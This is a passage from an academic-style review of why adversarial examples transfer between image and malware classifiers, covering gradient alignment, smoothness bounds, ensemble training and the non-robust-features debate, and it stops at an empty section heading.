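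Suppose the victim model makes a mistake once its loss rises by 1, its gradient has length 2, and the cosine between its gradient and the surrogate's is 0.3. A direct attack needs a perturbation of length 1/2 = 0.5, while a transferred attack needs one of length 1/(2 × 0.3), or about 1.67. If the victim's gradient had length 4 instead, the transferred attack would need only about 0.83.

Demontis and colleagues defined three measures. The first, S, is the size of the victim's gradient. The second, R, is the gradient alignment, cos θ. The third, V, is the variability of the source's loss, meaning the variance of its loss at a given point when the attacker redraws the training set:

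V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Loss variability, V, does not appear in the first-order formula, but it matters because an iterative attack climbs towards a peak in the source model's loss. If that peak depends on the particular images the source was trained on, it may not exist in the loss of a victim trained on a different sample. V is also related to R, the cosine between the two models' gradients. If each model's gradient combines a part common to all training samples with a part specific to its own sample, larger specific parts usually mean a smaller cosine.

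S can mislead when used to compare different kinds of model. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten makes its gradient and its score ten times larger but does not move its decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues compared S only between models that used the same learning algorithm. In their digit experiment, a logistic regression model had the largest S but was not the most vulnerable.

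### Simpler sources on digits and Android apps

For the digit experiment, source and victim models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 MNIST images of 8s and 9s, and the victims' outputs were not used to train the sources. Demontis and colleagues used linear SVMs, SVMs with a curved boundary, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), neural networks and random forests. They made a simple and a complex version of each, mostly by changing the strength of regularisation, which penalises large weights or otherwise limits how closely a model fits its training data. They used the forests only as victims because forests have no gradient.

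For every algorithm, the simple version had smaller input gradients, resisted direct attacks better and was a better source of transferable adversarial examples. Statistical tests comparing the two versions over ten repetitions gave p-values below 0.01 for all five algorithms with gradients, which is possible only if the simple version did better all ten times. The repetitions drew on the same collection of digits, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate datasets would be.

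Simple sources kept their advantage even when trained on only a fifth of the images. The perturbations made on them were larger than those needed to fool complex sources. The loss of a complex source often had a peak close to the original image, where an attack could stop without getting any closer to the victim's decision boundary.

Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio of the victim's error under transferred attack to its error under direct attack, as the formula predicts. Model pairs with better-aligned gradients also produced more similar perturbations. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the pairs were not independent because each model appeared in many of them.

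The malware experiment used DREBIN, with 5,000 yes-or-no features per app. Demontis and colleagues altered 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each. They didn't remove any features, to avoid breaking the malware. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps by mistake and counted how much malware escaped detection. Attacks from simpler source models transferred better, and gradient alignment predicted transfer, much as on digits.

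Random forests were the exception. They were easy to fool on digits, where Demontis and colleagues found a tree that classified an image as an 8 if one pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much more robust to the malware attack, which changed only a few features, while the digit attack changed nearly every pixel. This supports the suspicion that the trees' fragility caused their high error rates on digits.

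Wu and colleagues also found that simpler sources transferred better. On MNIST, with a budget of 40 brightness levels, FGSM examples made on a linear classifier fooled three deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time. Examples made on a network with eight hidden layers fooled the other models only 29% to 31% of the time. On ImageNet, the best sources combined high accuracy with relatively few parameters. Simplicity alone isn't enough, since examples made on linear SVMs transfer weakly to neural networks.

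### Why linear classifiers must share a direction

The first-order formula predicts transfer from alignment but does not explain why separately trained models should be aligned. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* proves that linear classifiers must be aligned if they classify the same data correctly.

Consider the linear classifier with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between its boundary and the nearest training image. Its weight vector w*, scaled to length 1, is a weighted sum of training images:

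w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class. Now take any other linear classifier that gets all the training images right, with weights w of length 1, offset b and margin γ. Because Σ αᵢyᵢ is zero, adding b changes nothing:

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ

The right-hand side is positive, so moving an image against w* also moves it towards the second classifier's boundary. Applying the same calculation to w* gives Σ αᵢ = 1/γ*, where γ* is the largest possible margin. The cosine between the two classifiers is therefore at least γ/γ*. For example, a classifier with half the largest margin has a cosine of at least 0.5 with w*.

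A second theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n images. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

images from each sample. Here ρ is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, B limits the length of its weight vector and R, in this formula only, limits the length of an image. With n = 10,000, ρ = 5% and BR = 5, the theorem guarantees at least 6,786 images per sample. With BR = 45, it guarantees none.

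The paper extends the result to some neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit outputs either zero or a positive number, and the final layer combines these outputs with non-negative weights. In such a network, the inputs classified as −1 form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Moving any input far enough in the direction from a training image of class −1 to one of class +1 takes it out of that region. If some input could move in that direction forever without leaving, convexity would imply that the class −1 image could too, but that image reaches the class +1 image, which is outside the region. The same direction therefore works against every such network that classifies the two images correctly.

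These theorems guarantee a shared direction, but the perturbation may have to be large, and an ordinary gradient attack on the source may not find it. The restriction to non-negative weights also excludes most networks in use. The theorem for networks covers only perturbations that move an input from class −1 to class +1, and the paper constructs a dataset on which the linear classifiers' shared direction does not fool such a network.

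### Nearly orthogonal gradients on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues measured the average cosine between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks on 100 images:

| Pair of networks | Average cosine | Victim accuracy after one large step |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNets | 0.03 to 0.04 | 16.7% |
| VGG-16 and any other network | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| GoogLeNet and a ResNet | 0.01 | 17.7% |

The last column shows the victims' accuracy, averaged over both directions of transfer. More than 80% of the examples transferred, even though the gradients were nearly at right angles.

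The cosines are small but well above chance. A 224 × 224 image with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. The cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. The measured cosines are 4 to 16 times that size. They are also averages over 100 images, which would reduce the typical chance value to about 0.0003. Real gradients vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, so chance cosines for single images may be larger, but chance would not make them consistently positive.

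A small cosine can be enough for transfer if the perturbation is large. Liu and colleagues' single steps had a distortion of about 23.5 brightness levels, so with a cosine of 0.02, the part along the victim's gradient had a distortion of 23.5 × 0.02 = 0.47. Direct attacks with an average distortion of 1.2 to 1.6 fooled every network on all 100 images, and they had not searched for the smallest distortion that would work, so 0.47 may be enough for many images. Random noise as large as the full step would typically contribute only 0.06 along the victim's gradient, and it would lower the loss half the time.

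This arithmetic removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain the results in detail. Two ResNets had up to four times the cosine of a ResNet and GoogLeNet, yet examples transferred between them hardly any better. Part of the reason may be that GoogLeNet was unusually sensitive to noise. A gradient at a single point is also a poor guide to the effect of such a large step. The exact change in the victim's loss is

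ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = ∫₀¹ δ·g(x + tδ) dt

so what counts is the victim's average gradient along the whole path from the original image to the altered one. The cosine at the original image describes only the start of that path.

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured how quickly gradients change by moving each pixel value at random by at most one brightness level and comparing the new gradient with the old one. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.84 for VGG-16 but only 0.64 for ResNet-50. If a network's gradient changes that much within one level, its direction at the original image may be of little use 20 levels away.

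Averaging gradients over several nearby images can bring out the part that two networks' gradients share. Suppose each network's gradient consists of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 7, with all the parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between the gradients is 1/(1 + 49) = 0.02. If the attacker averages the source's gradient over enough nearby images to shrink its private part to length 1, the cosine rises to 1/(√2 × √50) = 0.1. The perturbation then has five times the effect on the victim. Averaging does not shrink any private part that is the same across the nearby images.

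Wu and colleagues found this effect in real networks, where the source's averaged gradient aligned better with the victim's gradient than the source's gradient at the original image did. An iterative attack also combines gradients from many points, and the extra steps can make it much more effective. When Liu and colleagues used four source networks to attack a fifth at a distortion of about 17, a single step along the combined gradient left the fifth network with 19% to 23% accuracy, while 100 steps left it with at most 6%.

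Liu and colleagues suggested that single steps did poorly because the combined gradient was almost orthogonal to each network's own. But if four gradients are orthogonal to one another and equally long, each has a cosine of 0.5 with their average. A single step along the average should therefore affect each source network half as much as a step along that network's own gradient, which is much more than if the two directions were almost orthogonal. If the gradients differ in length, the effect on some of the four networks could be smaller.

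Jiang and Chen also tested whether alignment at the original image predicts the effect of random resizing, which attackers use to make perturbations transfer. With resizing, average success rose from 44.0% to 58.6% for one ordinary source model and fell from 76.0% to 65.7% for an adversarially trained one. A measure of alignment based on gradient signs barely changed, rising by 0.0053 for the ordinary source and falling by an average of 0.0004 for three adversarially trained ones. Alignment along the attack's path predicted which images would transfer better or worse after resizing, but alignment at the original image did not.

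### What smoothness adds

*TRS* (2021) combines gradient alignment with smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. A linear loss has β = 0. For a perturbation of length ε, the first-order prediction is wrong by at most βε²/2. In the earlier example, the transferred perturbation of length 1.67 is predicted to raise the victim's loss by 1. With β = 0.5, the actual rise could be from 0.31 to 1.69.

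From these two properties, the paper derives an upper bound on the probability P that a targeted example fools both the source F and the victim G:

P ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + κ_max)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ is a model's average loss on clean images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the target class on a clean image. B is the largest length of either model's gradient, and κ_max is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

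To fool a model, the perturbation must bring the target class's loss below the true class's loss. It can raise the true class's loss by about εB at most. It can also lower the target class's loss, but not at the full rate in both models unless their gradients point the same way. If the gradients are an angle θ apart, the best single direction for both models is θ/2 from each gradient, so its cosine with each is √((1 + cos θ)/2). An example can therefore fool both models only if at least one of them already had a high loss on the clean image, which is rare for models with a low average loss.

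When two models' gradients are orthogonal, a single perturbation can still have a cosine of 0.71 with each, so orthogonality offers limited protection. With average losses of 0.1, ℓ_min = 5, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.5, the bound is 8.0% for identical gradients and 7.2% for orthogonal ones. Raising βε² to 2 more than doubles the bound for orthogonal gradients, to 15.5%.

The lower bound for a targeted attack is

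P ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α)/(c_G + ε)]·√(2 − 2κ_min)

where α is the attack's failure rate on the source, η is a model's error rate on clean images and κ_min is the smallest cosine. The constants c_F and c_G compare losses before and after the attack, relative to the length of the gradient, with an allowance for β. The paper takes c_F from the image where this quantity is largest in the source, and c_G from the image where it is smallest in the victim.

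*TRS* interprets this bound as a positive constant minus a term that grows as the gradients diverge, but the constant need not be positive. With a perfect attack and no errors on clean images, the bound becomes

P ≥ (c_G − c_F − ε√(2 − 2κ_min))/(c_G + ε)

If the two models are identical, c_G cannot be larger than c_F, because c_G is a minimum and c_F a maximum of nearly the same quantity. The lower bound is then zero or less whenever its denominator is positive, even though every successful example must transfer. The upper bound is more useful.

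### Training an ensemble to share fewer weaknesses

*TRS* uses these ideas to train several networks whose combined answer should be harder to attack. For each pair of networks, it adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

λₐ|cos θ| + λ_b · max(‖g_F‖ + ‖g_G‖)

The maximum is over all images in a small box around the training image. The first penalty uses the absolute value because minimising the cosine itself would push the gradients in opposite directions, and the networks would tend to make conflicting predictions. The second penalty uses the steepest nearby point because a network that is flat at the training image can be steep just beside it.

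Leaving out the second penalty shows how little orthogonality achieves by itself. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 ensembles under direct attack:

| Training | One-step attack, budget 0.02 | PGD with 50 steps, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty and flatness at the training image | 35.8% | 15.7% |
| Both penalties, over the whole box | 44.2% | 50.5% |

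The ensemble trained with the cosine penalty alone did best against the one-step attack, which uses the gradient only at the original image. But it failed completely against the iterative attack, even with half the budget.

Full training also reduced transfer between the networks in the ensemble. GAL, a method with a similar cosine penalty but no smoothness penalty, left its networks vulnerable to one another's adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the *TRS* ensemble kept more than 25% accuracy against examples made on separately trained ensembles at a perturbation budget of 0.06, while all the other ensembles tested fell below 6%.

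These results do not show that the networks have different weaknesses, because the smoothness penalty shortens every network's gradient, which makes each one harder to fool from any source. *TRS* reports that this penalty contributed slightly more than the cosine penalty. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that adversarial training also makes models smoother but lowers their gradient similarity.

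### Where the cosine misleads

The cosine is the right measure for perturbations with a limited Euclidean length. Most ImageNet attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead, and then a step that follows the signs of the source's gradient raises the victim's loss by about

ε Σ sign(ĝᵢ)gᵢ

Suppose the source's gradient is (10, 1, 1, 1) and the victim's is (10, −4, −4, −4). Their cosine similarity is 0.71, but a sign step of size ε computed on the source changes the victim's loss by ε(10 − 4 − 4 − 4) = −2ε, so the attack lowers the loss it was meant to raise. A sign step computed on the victim raises the source's loss by ε(10 − 1 − 1 − 1) = 7ε. Transfer can therefore be asymmetric to first order even if both models are equally sensitive.

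Wu and colleagues' results suggest that differences in how easily victim models are fooled explain only part of the asymmetry in transfer. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. The two victims differed much less when the examples came from the two ResNets. Examples made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 58.0% of the time and DenseNet-121 49.2%, while those made on ResNet-101 fooled VGG-13 41.6% of the time and DenseNet-121 46.9%. The signs of the gradients or their changes along the path could explain the rest of the asymmetry.

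Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out another problem with the cosine. Classifiers trained for robustness have gradients close to zero at most pixels, so a cosine over the whole gradient may not show which pixels an attacker can use. A sign step changes a pixel by the full ε even when its gradient is tiny.

Two studies from 2026 found that the cosine did not predict transfer, but both tests have weaknesses. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), alignment on clean inputs had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the damage from transferred attacks. The p-value of 0.70 implies only about six pairs of models. The paper later attributed the apparent asymmetry in damage to a flawed stand-in model used to compute the attacks. If so, there was no real difference for the cosine to predict.

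*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) compared two attacks on radar-signal classifiers, VMI-FGSM and SSTA, using ResNet-18 as the source and three other networks as victims. VMI-FGSM had the higher gradient cosine for almost all of the plateau phase, but SSTA transferred better. The paper attributes this to VMI-FGSM finding narrow regions where the source and the victims happened to agree at exact input positions. If so, good alignment along the attack path is not enough for transfer when a small change to the signal stops the perturbation from working.

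## Classifiers trained only on mislabelled adversarial images

Gradient alignment measures how similar two models are, but it doesn't explain the similarity. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced it to the data, arguing that ordinary images contain faint patterns that predict the class. Classifiers learn these patterns because training rewards anything predictive, and an attack works by reversing them. Two models trained on similar images should learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them for one model should often fool the other.

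### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label, by at least some γ above 0, after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

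E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker can make a change of length 0.2.

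| Feature | Usefulness on ordinary images | Usefulness after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Second number | 0.89 | −0.89 |

The second number differs less between the classes but is more reliable, so a good classifier relies on it heavily. Ilyas and colleagues analysed data like this, where the two classes have bell-shaped distributions with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. In the example, each weight is the average divided by the variance, which gives 1 for the first number and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the second. A typical member of class A scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second number by 0.2 reduces the score to −3, while lowering the first by the same amount reduces it only to 4.8.

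A classifier trained on a fresh sample would estimate nearly the same averages and variances, so it would also give the second number a weight of about 40, and the same perturbation would fool it. The perturbation transfers in this simple case because the data alone determine the weights, whereas a neural network has many more ways to fit its data.

### The relabelling experiment

If attacks reverse patterns that predict the class, the perturbations themselves should contain enough information to teach a new model. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in five steps:

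1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.
2. For each training image, they chose a new class.
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network give that class, with a perturbation no longer than 0.5 in Euclidean length. Spread evenly, that is about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel value.
4. They replaced the image's label with the new class, so that an almost unchanged picture of a cat might now carry the label "deer".
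5. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The experiment had two versions: random relabelling, which gave each image a class drawn at random, and fixed relabelling, which moved every image to the next class in the list, so that all cats were labelled "deer" and all dogs "frog". Both were repeated on a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, using a perturbation budget of 3.

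| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the nine broad classes combine 203 original classes, 118 of which are dog breeds. Unless the test set was balanced, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither kind of relabelling would teach a classifier to always answer "dog", but the overall accuracy may be a poor measure of performance on the smaller classes.

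The CIFAR-10 classifiers also scored 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so the result does not depend on quirks of the original test images.

### Why fixed relabelling is the stricter test

In the two-number example, an attack on a typical member of class A changes it from (1, 0.1) to about (0.995, −0.1), because nearly all of the change goes into the number with the larger weight. Under fixed relabelling, its new label is B. A typical member of B becomes (−0.995, 0.1) and gets the label A. In the new training set, a positive first number predicts B, and so does a negative second number. On ordinary images, the first rule is usually wrong and the second is usually right, so a model that learned only the large, visible feature would do worse than guessing.

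Random relabelling has no such penalty, because the visible feature starts out unrelated to the new labels. The attack also shifts the visible feature slightly towards the new class, by 0.005 in the example. A model could learn from many such shifts and classify ordinary images well without using any non-robust feature.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. A linear model restricted to those features reached 23.5% accuracy after random relabelling and 6.81% after fixed relabelling. Robust features can therefore explain part of the result under random relabelling, and Goh called 23.5% a weak lower bound because a deeper model might extract more. Goh compares this figure with an accuracy of 88%, which is the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 accuracy was 63.3%. Under fixed relabelling, the robust features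 did worse than guessing, as expected if they point to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the model trained with fixed relabelling predicted the shifted class, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of its training images. It gave the correct class for 43.7% of ordinary test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the new model gave the correct class for only 5.8% and the shifted class for 65.5%. Perturbing and relabelling the images was therefore not enough to produce the useful signal in the first case, which came from what the ordinary network had learned.

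### From learnable perturbations to transfer

The experiment shows that the perturbations contain patterns a new model can learn and use on ordinary images. Transfer also requires a victim model trained on ordinary images to have learned the same patterns, even though plenty of visible ones were available.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the ResNet-50's perturbed images with fixed relabelling. They also trained the same architectures normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. The architectures that had learned more from the perturbations were easier to fool when trained normally. The pattern held when the researchers counted only targeted successes.

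This is the most direct evidence for the link, but it consists of five data points and one source network. An architecture similar to ResNet-50 might do well on both measures because of its design, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of shared data and shared design.

In a comment on the work, Eric Wallace suggested that the new model was copying the old one, a process known as distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the result held across architectures, so the new model could not be copying weights. Copying features, they said, was what they had hypothesized, and features that were useless on real images would have produced a useless copy. The reply makes a convincing case that predictive patterns exist, but it leaves open how often two networks would learn the same ones without copying. Engstrom and colleagues note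 that some architectures may be unable to learn a given non-robust feature. The XOR dataset that Tramèr and colleagues built is an artificial example of this.

### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also avoid the shared patterns. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 as the source, f, and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random weights. For an image of class y and a chosen wrong class t, the attack took PGD steps to reduce

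L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the source model towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten models on the right one. Nakkiran tested the resulting examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack, and counted an example as transferring only if this model predicted the chosen class. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment with both kinds of example. The last two columns show how often the resulting model predicted the true class and the shifted class on ordinary test images.

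| Attack and budget | Success on source | Transfer to a new network | Retrained model: true class | Retrained model: shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, max norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

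A new model trained on examples that fooled almost only their source model learned almost nothing correct. The table also weakens a secondary claim by Engstrom and colleagues, who cited the 43.7% and 16.2% as a sign that models can prefer non-robust features to robust ones. In Nakkiran's max-norm test with ordinary PGD, the retrained model followed the visible content more often.

The failure to learn may have another cause. The second term of the loss rewards any change that makes the ten networks classify the image more strongly as its original class. The perturbation could therefore strengthen the original class's non-robust features, and a model trained with fixed relabelling would learn to associate them with the wrong label. Random relabelling removes this problem, because the original class then has no consistent relation to the new label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested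 random relabelling on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Training on the non-transferring examples gave 11.3% accuracy, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary adversarial examples. The non-transferring perturbations do seem to contain almost no learnable signal about the class they produce.

Nakkiran called such examples "bugs", meaning faults of one classifier rather than properties of the data. A second experiment showed how such faults can arise even when the data have no fragile patterns. Each image was all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. Pixel values were near −1 or +1, so a linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data. After it had been trained until it memorised nearly all of the labels, including the wrong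 ones, changes of only 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image.

Nakkiran did not test whether the examples from this second experiment transfer. They might, if two networks memorised the same wrong labels and bent their decision boundaries in the same places. Different networks can share a fault, so transfer does not necessarily indicate a useful feature.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that repairing a model's faults would therefore not make it robust. They also considered Nakkiran's result further support for the link between learning from mislabelled adversarial images and transfer. When they added the non-transferring dataset to their comparison of architectures, it fit the same trend, since models learned little from it and few of its adversarial examples transferred.

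Both results can be true because an attack that follows the source model's gradient uses both patterns that other networks also learned and quirks specific to the source model. One way to tell these apart is to check whether a new model can learn from the perturbation.

### When two models make the same mistake

If an adversarial example contains features of a particular wrong class, different victim models should tend to predict that class. Waseda and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs, also in ten classes) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). They kept only examples that fooled the source model and whose original images both models classified correctly. They recorded whether the victim predicted the right class, the same wrong class as the source, or a different wrong class.

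Most of the victim models' errors were the same as the source model's. Across the main comparisons, the rate of same mistakes correlated with the overall transfer rate at above 0.99. Part of that correlation is inevitable because same mistakes make up most of the overall rate.

A test on 100 types of aircraft is more informative, because random errors would match the source model's only about 1% of the time. In targeted attacks from ResNet-18 on VGG-16, 6% to 10% of VGG-16's errors matched ResNet-18's. Errors matched far more often in untargeted attacks, although similarity between aircraft may explain many of these matches.

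On STL-10, about 20% of one-step targeted examples caused a different mistake in the target network than in the source network, even when the two had the same architecture and starting weights. Enlarging the perturbation increased the number of same mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues proposed that one example can contain features of several classes, and that different models weight those features differently. To test this, they made perturbations that pushed one network towards one random class and a second network towards another. On CIFAR-10, more than 90% of these perturbations succeeded on both networks. They then labelled the perturbed images with either the first network's class or the second's and trained new models on them.

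| Networks attacked (CIFAR-10) | Labels used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's class | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's class | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | First network's class | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Second network's class | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In most cases new models could learn either class from the same images, which supports the proposal. The exception is the ResNet-18 trained on VGG-16's classes, which reached only 10.2% accuracy. Waseda and colleagues count this as above chance, but in practice it is a failure. The result may mean that ResNet-18 does not readily learn the patterns VGG-16 uses, or that one training run went wrong. The labels were also random, so some of the other accuracies could come from leakage of robust features, which Goh measured.

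An ensemble attack should favour features that several networks use in the same way. Waseda and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using ResNet-18 alone and then using ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121, and tested both sets of adversarial images on VGG-16. With the ensemble, the number of images on which VGG-16 made the same mistake as ResNet-18 rose from 426 to 842, and the number on which it made a different mistake fell from 250 to 216. However, the ensemble examples fooled ResNet-18 on only 3,012 images, down from 4,586. As a share of the examples that fooled ResNet-18, same mistakes rose from 9.3% to 28.0%, and different mistakes also rose, from 5.5% to 7.2%. The ensemble therefore made VGG-16's errors more likely to match ResNet-18's, without making different mistakes rarer by this measure.

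### Models that learn without labels

All of these networks learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features would also help self-supervised learners, which train on unlabelled images. They used three kinds: a contrastive learner, which gives similar internal representations to altered copies of the same image; a masked-image model, which fills in missing patches; and a diffusion model, which removes added noise. After training each learner, they used a linear classifier to measure how much its representation reveals about the classes.

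The training images came from a second method by Ilyas and colleagues. It starts from an unrelated picture and makes small changes until an ordinary classifier's last internal layer responds as it would to an image of the labelled class. To make a dataset of robust features, the method instead uses an adversarially trained classifier and allows large changes.

Li, Wang and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four kinds of learning was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 with labelled training but only 0.141 for the diffusion model. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning and are not "real" features.

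One objection is that a model trained to reconstruct pictures has little reason to represent a faint perturbation, even one that predicts the label well. That may explain the results for the masked-image and diffusion models, but it explains the contrastive learner's result less well. When Li, Wang and colleagues made the perturbations on a contrastive model, starting from real images, a new contrastive learner reached 41.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a network trained with labels reached 22.2%. Contrastive learners can evidently pick up faint patterns, but not the same ones as networks trained with labels.

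The difference also appeared in transfer. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all trained with labels, but poorly between models trained in different ways, even when both were ResNets. All the attacks used the same classification loss, so the difference came from the trained models. For the original theory, this means that the training task, as well as the shared data, influences which patterns two networks have in common. Whether patterns that only some learners use count as "features" is a question of definition and does not affect the theory's prediction of transfer between networks trained with labels.

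### How many adversarial examples use shared features

Nakkiran built non-transferring examples on purpose. Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks produce them. They trained four more copies of the network under attack from different random weights and averaged the copies' class probabilities. For each successful adversarial example, they calculated

J = (distance between the copies' outputs on the original and altered image) / (typical distance for two ordinary images of those two classes)

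The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose an image of a cat is altered so that the source classifies it as a dog. If the alteration changes the copies' output as much as replacing the image with one of a real dog would, J is about 1. If their output hardly changes, J is near 0, and Crawford and colleagues call the example an adversarial bug.

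The table shows the share of successful targeted examples with J below 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
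| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

With an ordinary network and a perturbation budget of 8/255, nearly every successful example also affected the copies, but most did not when the budget was very small. Crawford and colleagues concluded that small perturbations depend on quirks of the individual network, while larger ones are large enough to change shared features.

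A low J could also mean that the perturbation changed a shared feature just enough to cross the source's boundary but not enough to move the copies. The SAM results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Crawford and colleagues used the copies' gradients to find the smallest perturbation that would fool each network, assuming that such a perturbation must use shared features. Its average length was 0.38 for both ordinary training and SAM, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. SAM had therefore not made shared features harder to change, yet it more than halved the proportion of low-J examples at 1/255 and 3/255. If those examples had merely changed shared features too little, SAM should have had less effect on them.

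J measures transfer, so it cannot be used to show that examples using shared features transfer. Crawford and colleagues therefore needed evidence that did not involve the copies. They made examples at 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples still produced the chosen class 95.1% of the time, but examples made with Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time. The source model assigned 85.7% of the latter to their original class again. The private part of a perturbation therefore depends on the exact position and colour of the pixels, which fits the success of random resizing in targeted attacks.

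Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the datasets made from robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on such images gave a CIFAR-10 classifier 48.2% accuracy under attacks of Euclidean length 0.25, compared with 4.5% after training on ordinary images. They took this as evidence that vulnerability comes partly from the data. In the newer test, a classifier trained this way had 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. Only 9.6% of the successful examples at 8/255 had a J below 0.1, so most seemed to use shared features. The classifier had apparently found new non-robust features in images that were supposed to contain only robust ones, so a dataset limits which features a network can learn but does not fully determine which ones it learns.

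### Perturbations that affect people

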